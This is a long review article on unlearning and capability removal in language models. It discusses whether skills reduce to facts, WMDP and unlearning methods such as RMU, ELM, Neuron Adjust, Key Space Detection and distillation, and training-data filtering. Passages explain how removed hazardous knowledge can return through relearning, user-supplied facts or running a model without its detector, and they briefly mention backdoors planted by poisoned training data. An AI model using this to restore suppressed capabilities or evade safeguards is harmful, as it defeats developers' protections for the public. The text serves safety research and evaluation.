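The first part is knowledge of reactions. Paracetamol contains an amide, which here is a nitrogen atom bonded to a small fragment called an acetyl group. Chemists know the general rule that many nitrogen compounds form amides with reagents that supply this group, and the particular fact that 4-aminophenol reacts this way to give paracetamol.

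The second part is a search that runs backwards from the product. The planner finds a bond that a known reaction could have formed, splits the molecule there, and repeats the process for each piece until all the pieces are available from suppliers. For paracetamol, one split at the amide is enough. Longer routes need judgement about which splits to try. If there were 50 ways to make each compound, there would be over 300 million possible five-step routes.

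The planner also has to judge whether each step would work. An acetyl group could attach to 4-aminophenol at either the nitrogen or the oxygen. The nitrogen reacts more readily, so the plan is sound, but too much reagent could make the oxygen react too. For a new molecule, the planner has to weigh several such considerations at once, including how much product to expect and how hard it would be to purify.

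The last part is laboratory skill, such as recognising when a reaction has finished, getting crystals to form, and suspecting an impurity when the product has the wrong colour. Manuals describe some of this, but people learn much of it by doing it, and text may never convey the rest.

Deleting facts could remove the textbook route, but a model that still knows the structure of paracetamol and the general rule about amides could derive it again. Deleting the general rule would do much wider damage, because amide bonds also link the building blocks of every protein. A developer could delete particular facts about reactivity, but could less easily delete the ability to weigh them when judging feasibility. The search would be even harder to remove. Deleting every description of it might leave a model unable to name the method but still able to plan backwards, as it does in mathematics or when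 scheduling a project. Laboratory skill can't be deleted if the text never conveyed it, though the same gap limits how much a text-based model can help.

Barez and colleagues argue that after a developer removes a particular synthesis pathway, a model may rebuild it from harmless knowledge that remains, or find a different pathway to the same product. They make the same point about computer security, where basic programming concepts may be enough to reconstruct a removed technique. They don't measure how often this happens.

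### Knowing how and knowing that

Whether skills consist of facts is also an old dispute in philosophy. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the view, now called intellectualism, that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives one reconstruction of Ryle's main argument:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it.
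2. According to intellectualism, this knowledge consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate the proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself an action.

The first premise implies that contemplating the proposition requires knowing how to contemplate it. The second and third imply that this requires contemplating a further proposition, and so on without end. Nobody could then act, so intellectualism must be false if the other premises are true.

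Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that the first premise holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without intentionally contemplating that fact. If contemplation need not be intentional, it doesn't require further know-how and the regress stops. Carl Ginet had earlier rejected the third premise because people turn doorknobs without considering any proposition about doors.

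Ryle's defenders think this only moves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that one can still ask whether a person entertains the proposition properly, and doing that properly looks like know-how. Stanley later appealed to automatic mechanisms to stop the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that these mechanisms can't adequately explain skilled action.

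A more intuitive objection is that knowing facts doesn't seem to be enough for knowing how to do something. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The listener now knows of a way to swim, but might still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often answer that the swimmer must know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", which critics find obscure or circular. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can already execute.

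If Pavese is right, a skill consists of propositional knowledge, but in a form that one doesn't acquire just by reading a sentence. Deleting the sentences that describe the skill might then leave it intact, as we would also expect if Ryle is right. So the philosophical dispute doesn't settle whether deleting facts removes skills from a language model, which depends on how the model stores them.

Another of Ryle's arguments, adapted from Lewis Carroll, is closer to the problem of derivable facts. A student understands the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the original premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to use it, and that more information can't replace this ability. Likewise,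 a model could complete the sentence "A parent's parent is a ..." and still fail to apply the rule to Ada and Carl. It could also apply the rule reliably without being able to state it.

Human memory offers some evidence that separate systems handle facts and skills. After surgery for epilepsy, a patient known as HM could no longer form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star seen only in a mirror. Pavese points out, as do Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, that HM needed fresh instructions before each trial, so his performance still depended partly on knowing facts about the task. The case involves a motor skill in a human brain, so it is weak evidence about how a transformer stores the ability to write code.

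Philosophers also disagree about whether know-how requires being able to act. A pianist who loses both arms can't play but arguably still knows how to. Similarly, an output filter that blocks every chess move stops a model from using its chess skill, but anyone who runs the model without the filter can use that skill again.

### Whether skills rest on removable facts

The corresponding question about language models is whether a developer can remove a skill by removing information it needs. Roger, who with Deeb designed the retraining test for deleted facts, thinks this would work for most skills. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions (functions that call themselves) requires knowing certain patterns. He thinks the models of 2024 could not have rediscovered recursion on their own, so removing those patterns would have removed the skill.

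A commenter replied that networks seem to use different circuits for arbitrary facts and for skills, which might make skills easier to remove. Researchers have interpreted and edited a few circuits that implement skills, but they have not yet managed to interpret large collections of random facts. Barez and colleagues expect capabilities to be harder to remove than knowledge because they think capabilities are more spread out.

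Roger's argument holds only if the skill depends on the information, the model can't work the information out again, and the user can't supply it. The first condition is plausible for Python. The second becomes less likely to hold as models reason better, and Roger expects the set of abilities that can't be removed this way to grow. The third clearly fails for Python, since anyone can paste a manual into the prompt.

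An evaluator can find out what a deletion removed by putting the missing information in the prompt and repeating the test on new instances. If the model succeeds again, the deletion removed only knowledge that the skill needed. Such a deletion may still be useful when the information is secret or hard to find. If the model still fails, the deletion has probably damaged the skill itself or the model's ability to use the information in the prompt.

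### Which documents support an answer

If skills were collections of facts, we would expect a model's answer to a reasoning question to depend on documents that contain the answer or its steps. Ruis and colleagues tested this in 2024 with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. In simplified form,

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

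Here g(text) is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A document has a large positive influence if learning from it also makes the answer more likely. Nobody can compute H exactly for a large model, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation.

They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations, and each model got two of these three tasks. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million documents from the training data by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500.

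For the 7B model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. The 35B model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain the drop from 55% to 30%.

The gap would mean little if the documents didn't contain the answers to the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the collection and found steps towards the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and none of these steps were in the top 500 documents. But they found a complete answer to only one of the 20, and only three steps for the slope and equation questions. So the comparison is fairly convincing for arithmetic, but the answers for slopes and equations may have been too rare to rank highly.

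The evidence about which documents did rank highly is better. For questions about slopes, documents that explained the method in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced the answer to one question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type. Most factual questions didn't show this pattern, and most control questions, which resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, didn't either. Similar wording therefore doesn't explain most of the effect, though similar formatting explained some of it.

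Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from documents that demonstrate them. If so, deleting worked examples with particular numbers is unlikely to remove the skill. A developer would have to counteract the many documents that teach the method, including code written for other purposes. But the analysis covered only simple mathematics and a sample of 5 million documents from the training data, and it left out later fine-tuning.

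Later work raises doubts about influence functions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that support a particular fact or grammatical pattern, to check whether influence functions pick out the sentences that made a difference. On average they did, but for facts at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both things that the fact connects. In the models trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two.

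Such rankings therefore often miss documents that state a fact, so the 55% and 30% that Ruis and colleagues found may be too low. Correcting for the missed documents would widen the gap between facts and reasoning, unless the rankings miss answers to reasoning questions just as often. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test reasoning, and their models were far smaller.

Their retraining also shows that a model's ability to recall a fact does not depend entirely on the documents that state it. Removing the sentences that connected the two parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one part, lowered accuracy on Wikipedia-supported facts from 20.5% to only 17.3%. The models could apparently guess many answers from general patterns or related facts.

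### Facts and skills in the weights

The commenter's claim about separate circuits has some direct support. Fartale and colleagues identified the parts of a 7-billion-parameter model that were more active during recall and those that were more active during reasoning, then disabled each set. Disabling the recall parts reduced accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts reduced it by 14% on reasoning and 3% on recall. But there were only 30 questions of each type, so these effects amount to a few answers. A model could also answer some of the "reasoning" questions from memory, because they asked which continent a capital is in after stating its country and that country's continent.

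Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a less clear division. They measured how sharply a model's loss, averaged over many texts, changes when its weights move in different directions. This average curvature is high in directions that matter for many texts and low in those that matter for only a few. They removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, hoping to remove memorised passages and preserve general abilities. The table shows how much of the original performance remained.

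| Kind of task | Performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, while logic survived, so the weights don't divide neatly into facts and skills. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

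Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, in which case some of its apparent arithmetic skill was recall. Or precise calculation may be a real skill that is as fragile as a fact because it needs specialised directions that other tasks rarely use. The effect also varied among facts, with accuracy barely changing on common ones, such as a country's largest city, but falling by 78% on company chief executives. Removal may therefore depend more on how widely the model uses a piece of its weights than on whether we call the content a fact or a skill.

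### Derived capabilities

Sometimes a developer has to remove a skill because of where it came from. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model on step-by-step mathematical solutions, called reasoning traces, that another company's model generated. The traces make its model better at mathematics, but the company had no permission to use them and now has to make the model unlearn them.

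The main benefit of training on the traces is that the model also gets better at solving other problems. Making it fail on the problems in the traces would be easy, but wouldn't remove that broader improvement. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability, meaning a competence that plausibly comes from the forget set, alone or together with other training data, and extends beyond the examples in it.

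Suppose the model solves 70% of new competition problems, and a model retrained without the traces would solve 55%. Strict unlearning should then lower the score to about 55%, matching the retrained model. If the model refuses the original problems but still scores 70% on new ones, it has kept the benefit of the traces. If it scores 10%, it has lost mathematical ability that the company was entitled to keep.

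Yoon and colleagues recommend testing on problems unlike those in the forget set and comparing the result with a retrained model or the best available substitute. If the traces were added late in training, a checkpoint saved just before then would be a good substitute. If they were mixed in from the start, it is much harder to tell how much of the skill they contributed.

Yoon and colleagues' category of "derived capability" is wider than procedural capability. It also includes habits of style, facts that a model can still recover after it has stopped stating them, and harmful behaviour triggered by poisoned training examples. These all originate in the forget set, whereas a procedural capability is defined by what the model can do, whatever data taught it.

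### Borderline cases

Knowing a programming language partly means knowing facts about it. A Python programmer has to learn a few dozen reserved words and the names of many library functions. Programming itself is a skill, and much of it carries over from one language to another. A model that lost Python's syntax but could still program in Java would probably write decent Python with a manual in the prompt. By the definition above, it would have lost the capability of writing Python unaided, but not the capability of programming.

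Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that programming belongs with reasoning. They identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Code-understanding tasks shared many more of these neurons with arithmetic and logic tasks than with natural-language tasks. Disrupting the neurons for one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The study didn't include factual recall as a domain, so it doesn't test whether facts and skills are separate.

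A natural language is harder to classify. Vocabulary is a large set of arbitrary associations, such as "chien" meaning "dog", which look like facts. Producing a correct sentence that nobody has written before is a skill. Grammar has features of both. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that correctly used words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance. That piece of grammar depended on identifiable sentences. But they also cite a 2024 experiment in which models never saw phrases like "a beautiful five days" in training and still learned to handle them, with the help of related constructions. So deleting examples could remove some parts of a language, but models might still learn other parts from the remaining text.

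Toxicity is not a procedural capability, because it is a disposition and not a task that the model gets right or wrong. We would measure it by counting insults in the model's responses to ordinary prompts. Writing insults is a capability, which we would measure by asking the model for a villain's lines in a play and judging the best it can do.

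## Disabling a capability in a trained model

Most experiments on hazardous capabilities report the share of WMDP's multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. Such experiments rarely test models on new instances of a task.

### What a WMDP score measures

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 questions that specialists wrote at a cost of over $200,000. To avoid spreading dangerous information, the questions cover topics that lead up to the hazardous knowledge, border on it or form part of it, so the benchmark is a proxy even for knowledge. It seems to be a decent proxy, because a model's accuracy on 122 biology questions that the team withheld as too sensitive was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

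A multiple-choice score is a weaker proxy for capability. Li and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to turn its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. They think a low score is more informative because the model probably lacks the necessary knowledge. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but after unlearning, a low score can also mean that the model still has the knowledge and no longer picks the right letter. Even if the knowledge is gone, the skill may return once a user supplies the missing facts.

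WMDP does test some skills, since a number of the cybersecurity questions require the model to read code. But Li and colleagues left chemistry, the domain closest to synthesis planning, out of their unlearning experiments. They used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they weren't sure that the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

The multiple-choice format causes a further problem. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the biology part of WMDP, and also had the models answer in their own words. A separate model then judged whether each written answer implied the correct one, and 70% of the original model's answers did.

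NPO and RMU looked equally effective on multiple choice, with accuracies of 28% and 27%, where guessing scores 25%. Only 2% of NPO's written answers implied the correct one, compared with 16% of RMU's. But NPO also did more damage to the model's other abilities. Its MMLU accuracy was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU, and it lost much more of the ability to follow instructions and solve word problems. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, NPO's answer is a meaningless string repeated several times. NPO's lower score on written answers therefore doesn't make it the better method, because a model that has trouble writing coherent text can also score very low.

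These written answers are still answers to factual questions. The study also tests procedures, using the instructions and word problems, but only to check what the model kept. Tests of whether a procedure is gone come from experiments on harmless skills. Some of those experiments reuse the two best-known methods for hazardous domains, so we cover these methods first.

### RMU: scrambling the representations

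Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, trains the model to compute useless vectors when it reads text from the unwanted domain. It starts by choosing a layer and drawing a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. Let h(t) be the vector that the model being trained computes for token t at that layer, and h₀(t) the vector that a frozen copy of the original computes. The two losses are

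L_forget = E[average over tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²], on the forget set

L_retain = E[average over tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²], on the retain set

and training minimises

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The constant c sets the length of the target vector. Li and colleagues found that when an early layer's vectors for hazardous text are much longer than usual, later layers have difficulty processing them. The weight α sets the balance between forgetting and retention. With α at zero, the model could map every text to c·u and lose all its capabilities, while a huge α would leave it almost unchanged. The right value is hard to guess. When Atil and colleagues let training adjust α in their own variant, it ended up at values from 0.41 to 78 for four models of similar size.

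RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. The forget sets were biology papers and documents from software repositories, not the WMDP questions, so accuracy on the questions would drop only if the forgetting generalised from those texts. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. A retain set of related but harmless biology worked less well, apparently because it retaught the model some of the forgotten material.

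A drawback of using Wikipedia is that nothing in it marks the boundary between hazardous and ordinary virology for training. After RMU, the model kept its accuracy on college biology and college computer science but lost much of it on MMLU's introductory questions about virology and computer security.

### ELM: the model's own judgement as the training signal

RMU specifies what should happen inside the model, but not what the model should write. ELM, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, starts from the output. The idea is that a language model can judge whether a text sounds like an expert's, because it assigns the text a higher probability after an introduction such as "written by an expert" than after "written by a novice". By Bayes' rule,

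P(novice | text) / P(expert | text) ∝ P(text | novice) / P(text | expert)

so the model's ordinary predictions are enough to compute the judgement, and no separate classifier is needed. For each next token x, ELM defines a target distribution

P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

where every probability comes from the original model, given the text so far, and η sets the strength of the change. Training then pulls the edited model's predictions on the forget set towards this target.

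Suppose a technical term has probability 0.4 as the next word and a vague one has 0.1. With the expert introduction the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05, and with the novice introduction they are 0.1 and 0.2. If η is 1, the technical term gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.1/0.6, or about 0.07, and the vague one gets 0.1 × 0.2/0.05, or 0.4. The technical term goes from four times as likely as the vague one to about one-sixth as likely.

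A second loss keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. Smaller models tend to write gibberish about the erased subject, so ELM adds a third loss for them, which trains them on text generated from the target distribution.

Basing the target on the model's own classifications mattered more for biology than for computer security. When Gandikota and colleagues used a random target instead, accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 57.9%, but accuracy on the computer security questions still fell to 28.7%, almost as low as with the full method.

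### Results on bodies of knowledge

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Yi figures come from Li and colleagues and the others from Gandikota and colleagues.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
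| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Yi 34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi 34B, RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, ELM | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 |

The rankings above deserve little weight, because how well each team tuned each method seems to matter about as much as the method itself. On Llama, ELM looks clearly better than RMU, but Fan and colleagues applied RMU to the same model and got 27% on biology with an MMLU accuracy of 60%, far better than the RMU row above. ELM did poorly in their tests, where 38% of its written answers still implied the correct one.

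Both teams also checked whether the knowledge remained inside the models by training linear probes to predict the correct answers from the internal vectors. The probes did little better than guessing, but as with erased attributes, a nonlinear predictor might still succeed. Li and colleagues say that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than remove it. There is a similar doubt about ELM. In one printed example, the edited model responds to a question about vaccine development with rambling text and then a comment that the subject sounds too dangerous to pursue, which looks more like avoidance than a lack of knowledge.

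All the targets in these tests were bodies of knowledge. Besides the WMDP domains, Gandikota and colleagues tried removing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. ELM lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the novels from 66.4% to 38.3%, while RMU lowered it only to 51.0%. None of these experiments tested whether a model could still carry out a task. ELM could in principle be extended to skills, for instance by training a model to play chess as it predicts a novice would. But a model that imitates a novice must be able to tell good moves from bad ones, so the skill might well survive in some form.

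Atil and colleagues reduced toxic output by only 2–3% with a knowledge-removal loss, compared with 6–24% with a loss they designed to reduce toxicity.

### Two methods for coding, arithmetic and languages

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) targets skills directly and represents each one by a benchmark. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, MBPP contains short Python programming tasks, and MLQA tests reading comprehension in seven languages. The paper's two methods act while the model runs, without changing its weights.

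Neuron Adjust changes the values of individual neurons in the MLPs. It first runs the model on examples of the skill to remove and of a skill to keep, and fits a normal distribution to each neuron's values in both cases. Later, when a neuron takes a value v that is more typical of the unwanted skill, the method usually replaces it with

v_new = μ_keep − σ_keep · (v − μ_remove)/σ_remove

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. The probability of replacement rises with how much better v fits the unwanted skill.

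Suppose a developer wants to remove arithmetic, and a neuron averages 4 on arithmetic, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 on coding, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the arithmetic mean and almost impossible for coding, so the method nearly always replaces it with 0.5, one standard deviation below the coding mean. The minus sign in the formula is deliberate, because it reverses the signal the neuron was carrying while putting the neuron in its normal range for coding. In the experiments on arithmetic and coding, the method adjusted between 0.5% and 3% of the neurons, choosing those whose means differed most.

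Key Space Detection looks at all the neurons of a layer together. The list of their values is the "key" from the account of how MLPs store facts. For each neuron, the method computes the mean and standard deviation over the questions that call for the unwanted skill, which gives a box of keys:

mean − a · (standard deviation) < value < mean + a · (standard deviation), for every neuron

If the key for a new question falls inside the box, the system stops and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with *a* set between 15 and 20 contained all the arithmetic questions and none of the coding questions. A box this wide can still be selective because a key has to fall within the limits for thousands of neurons at once.

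When Key Space Detection was set to block both math and coding, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K and from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 64.9% to 64.8%. In most of the other experiments, the method reduced scores on the target skill by over 80% of their original value and scores on other skills by less than 10%. Li, Sun and Weng ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so a typical run would be somewhat worse.

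These are the best numbers for any method described here, but Key Space Detection doesn't disable a skill at all. Like an output filter, it recognises a request and declines it, and anyone who runs the model without the detector gets the full skill back. The detector also knows the skill only through one benchmark. A model may need arithmetic to scale a recipe or check a budget, and nothing in the experiments shows that such requests would fall inside a box fitted to GSM8K. (The team did use a stricter version of MBPP, but it adds more checks of each program and no new kinds of task.)

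Neuron Adjust is closer to disabling the skill, since the model still generates an answer but computes it with altered values. It was also less selective. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi did fairly little damage to other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic substantially damaged at least one other. Because the weights are unchanged, the skill is absent only while the adjustment is on.

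### Letting the model write its own forget set

To use a method that changes the weights, someone has to choose texts that represent the capability. According to Qiu and colleagues, researchers usually handle abstract targets such as capabilities this way, by collecting samples and unlearning those. But if the capability is programming, a collection of programs written by other people may miss much of what the model can do and include things it can't.

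In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) have the model produce the samples instead. They search for instructions that make it generate varied material relevant to the target. Variety matters because a thousand near-identical sorting programs would represent only a small part of the ability to code.

The removal step relies on a kind of arithmetic with weights. Training small added matrices on the generated samples gives a weight change that makes the model more inclined to produce such material, and subtracting this change should do the opposite. The subtraction also harms other abilities, so the next step trains a second set of matrices on the retain set and adds them. The procedure can repeat this cycle, with

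new weights = old weights + λ · (retain change) − μ · (forget change)

At each subtraction, the value of μ must either remove at least 90% of the remaining target behaviour or reduce that behaviour by more than it reduces the model's useful ability. The value of λ must then restore at least 95% of that useful ability.

Xie and colleagues tested this on coding, toxicity and the recognition of names in text, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. Across the three, self-generated samples worked at least as well as external ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 36.5% to 4.8%, but was 40.4% with RMU. The method uses no detector, so it does act on the model's ability or inclination to produce the material, though it is less clear which of the two it changes. Subtracting a habit of writing code when asked might lower a coding score even if the model could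 still program, and the toxicity result concerns inclination rather than ability.

None of these experiments tried to remove tool use, the ability to call an outside program such as a calculator and use what it returns. Tool use would make a good test because it combines facts with a skill. The format of a call is a handful of facts, which a user could supply again in the prompt. Knowing when a calculator would help, and what to do with its answer, is a skill that probably overlaps with most other kinds of planning. A developer who hosts the model can disconnect the calculator, which limits what the model can do without removing anything from it.

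### Why neighbouring skills suffer

Li, Sun and Weng compared their methods with selective pruning, an older method that switches off the neurons that matter more for the unwanted skill than for the one to keep. Selective pruning could remove arithmetic and leave coding largely intact. But when they used it to remove coding and keep arithmetic, the model produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of its neurons switched off.

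They think the likely cause is that coding and arithmetic share neurons. In a small Gemma model, they examined two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and operators, and found that both also responded to numbers. Two neurons are not much evidence, but the idea fits Han and colleagues' finding that code-understanding tasks share many of their most important neurons with arithmetic and logic. Shared neurons don't explain why the damage was so lopsided, however.

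The same problem arises when a method edits weights. A layer multiplies its input vector h by a matrix W. If unlearning changes W by ΔW, the output changes by ΔW·h, which is zero only if h lies in the null space of ΔW. An edit meant to disable an unwanted task will therefore also affect wanted tasks that produce similar vectors.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to separate the two with geometry. "Dual-use" describes fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The method runs the model on harmless requests from the field and finds the main directions in which their vectors lie, enough to cover 95% of their variation (measured from zero). If the columns of V are those directions, unlearning may change the weights only by

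ΔW · (I − VVᵀ)

This expression is zero for any vector made up of the protected directions. These directions took up only about 8% of the dimensions on average in the layers that the method edits, which seems to leave plenty of room for the edits.

The directions that the method leaves unprotected are useful only if hazardous requests produce vectors with a large enough component along them. Suppose harmless requests produce the vector (1, 0) and hazardous ones produce (1, 1). The method protects the first coordinate and can act on the second. If hazardous requests produced (1, 0.1) instead, the method would need a change ten times as large for the same effect, so protecting the harmless skill would largely protect the hazardous one too.

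Ronchetti tested the method on four recent models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The table gives the results, again in per cent, for the version that uses gradient ascent. The last two columns give the shares of hazardous and harmless requests that the model complied with, measured on 519 matched pairs.

| Model | WMDP cyber | MMLU | Hazardous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
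| Qwen3.5 4B, before | 49.3 | 73.9 | 22.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, after | 48.0 | 72.9 | 3.9 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, before | 41.1 | 57.1 | 30.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | 40.6 | 56.3 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B, before | 42.7 | 58.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B, after | 42.1 | 58.2 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Granite 4.2 3B, before | 38.4 | 52.4 | 78.0 | 99.6 |
| Granite 4.2 3B, after | 28.1 | 32.3 | 66.9 | 99.8 |

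Qwen refused far more hazardous requests after the edit, but its knowledge of the field hardly changed. The edit seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. SmolLM3 almost never refused requests before the edit, and that didn't change afterward. Only Granite's WMDP accuracy fell a long way, and its general knowledge fell with it. Ronchetti found the same loss of general knowledge in every configuration with a large drop in WMDP accuracy, including those of a second version that edits the weights in a single step.

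The last column measures whether the model complied with harmless requests, not how well it carried them out. Granite complied with 99.8% of them after losing 20 points on MMLU, so its answers may have become much worse without affecting this measure. To show that a neighbouring skill has survived, a test would have to assess the quality of the answers.

### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's outputs

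Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a skill removed by fine-tuning often returns after a little further training. To find out whether better unlearning would solve this, they set up a case in which the unlearning was as good as it could be, judging by the model's behaviour.

Researchers trained small models from scratch on two pairs of skills, aiming to remove one skill from each pair. One model, with 100 million parameters, learned English and Korean from a billion tokens each, and Korean was the skill to remove. Another learned the four operations of arithmetic, and the researchers wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each pair, they also trained a reference model on data without the unwanted skill. They then trained the model that had learned both skills to copy the reference model's outputs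 until the two behaved almost identically.

The copy still relearned the missing skill much faster than the reference model did. The two models gave nearly the same answers, even on the forget set, so testing their ordinary outputs would not have shown that the copy retained something in its weights that the reference model never had.

By contrast, a randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the reference model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model seems to have relearned slowly because it received only what the old one expressed, so any knowledge of Korean that never appeared in the old model's outputs wasn't passed on.

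In practice there is no perfect reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to produce the teacher. Distillation made the unlearning harder to reverse with all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU, but the results depended on the quality of the teacher. On arithmetic, RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, the skills to be removed. A method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain about the unwanted problems did better, with 80% and 1.3%, and the unlearning was also harder to reverse in its distilled student.

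Because training a new model from scratch is expensive, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + α · β · (random noise)

where α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights), and β scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model, using the undamaged one as its teacher. More damage makes the skill harder to bring back but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as hard to reverse as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs them for all of it.

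This method has the best claim, of those covered here, to disabling a skill. It leaves no detector to switch off, and the arithmetic problems were held out of training, so they come closer to testing procedure than WMDP does. But the conditions were favourable. Korean text is easy to tell from English and made up half the training data, while a hazardous skill might draw on small amounts of material scattered across many subjects. The models were also tiny. Distillation would not prevent a capable model that kept addition from working out multiplication by adding repeatedly.

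The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma 2 2B, and the removed material became harder to bring back in both biology and computer security. But MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and some existing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they didn't distil for long enough, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. A developer with the full training data and more computing power could test whether longer distillation improves the results.

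## Withholding or isolating a capability during training

Lee and colleagues judged their distilled models against models that had never learned the unwanted skill. Developers can try to produce such a model directly by leaving the unwanted material out of the training data, or by confining what the model learns from it to weights that they later delete. Leaving the material out satisfies strict unlearning by definition, but the model may still learn the capability from the remaining data.

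### Leaving out documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology texts that might be relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. Their strong filter removed all such documents, about 8% of the main training data. In the last phase of training, their weak filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and let about half of them back in. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

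The usual multiple-choice scores measured the effect of filtering poorly, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that test, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

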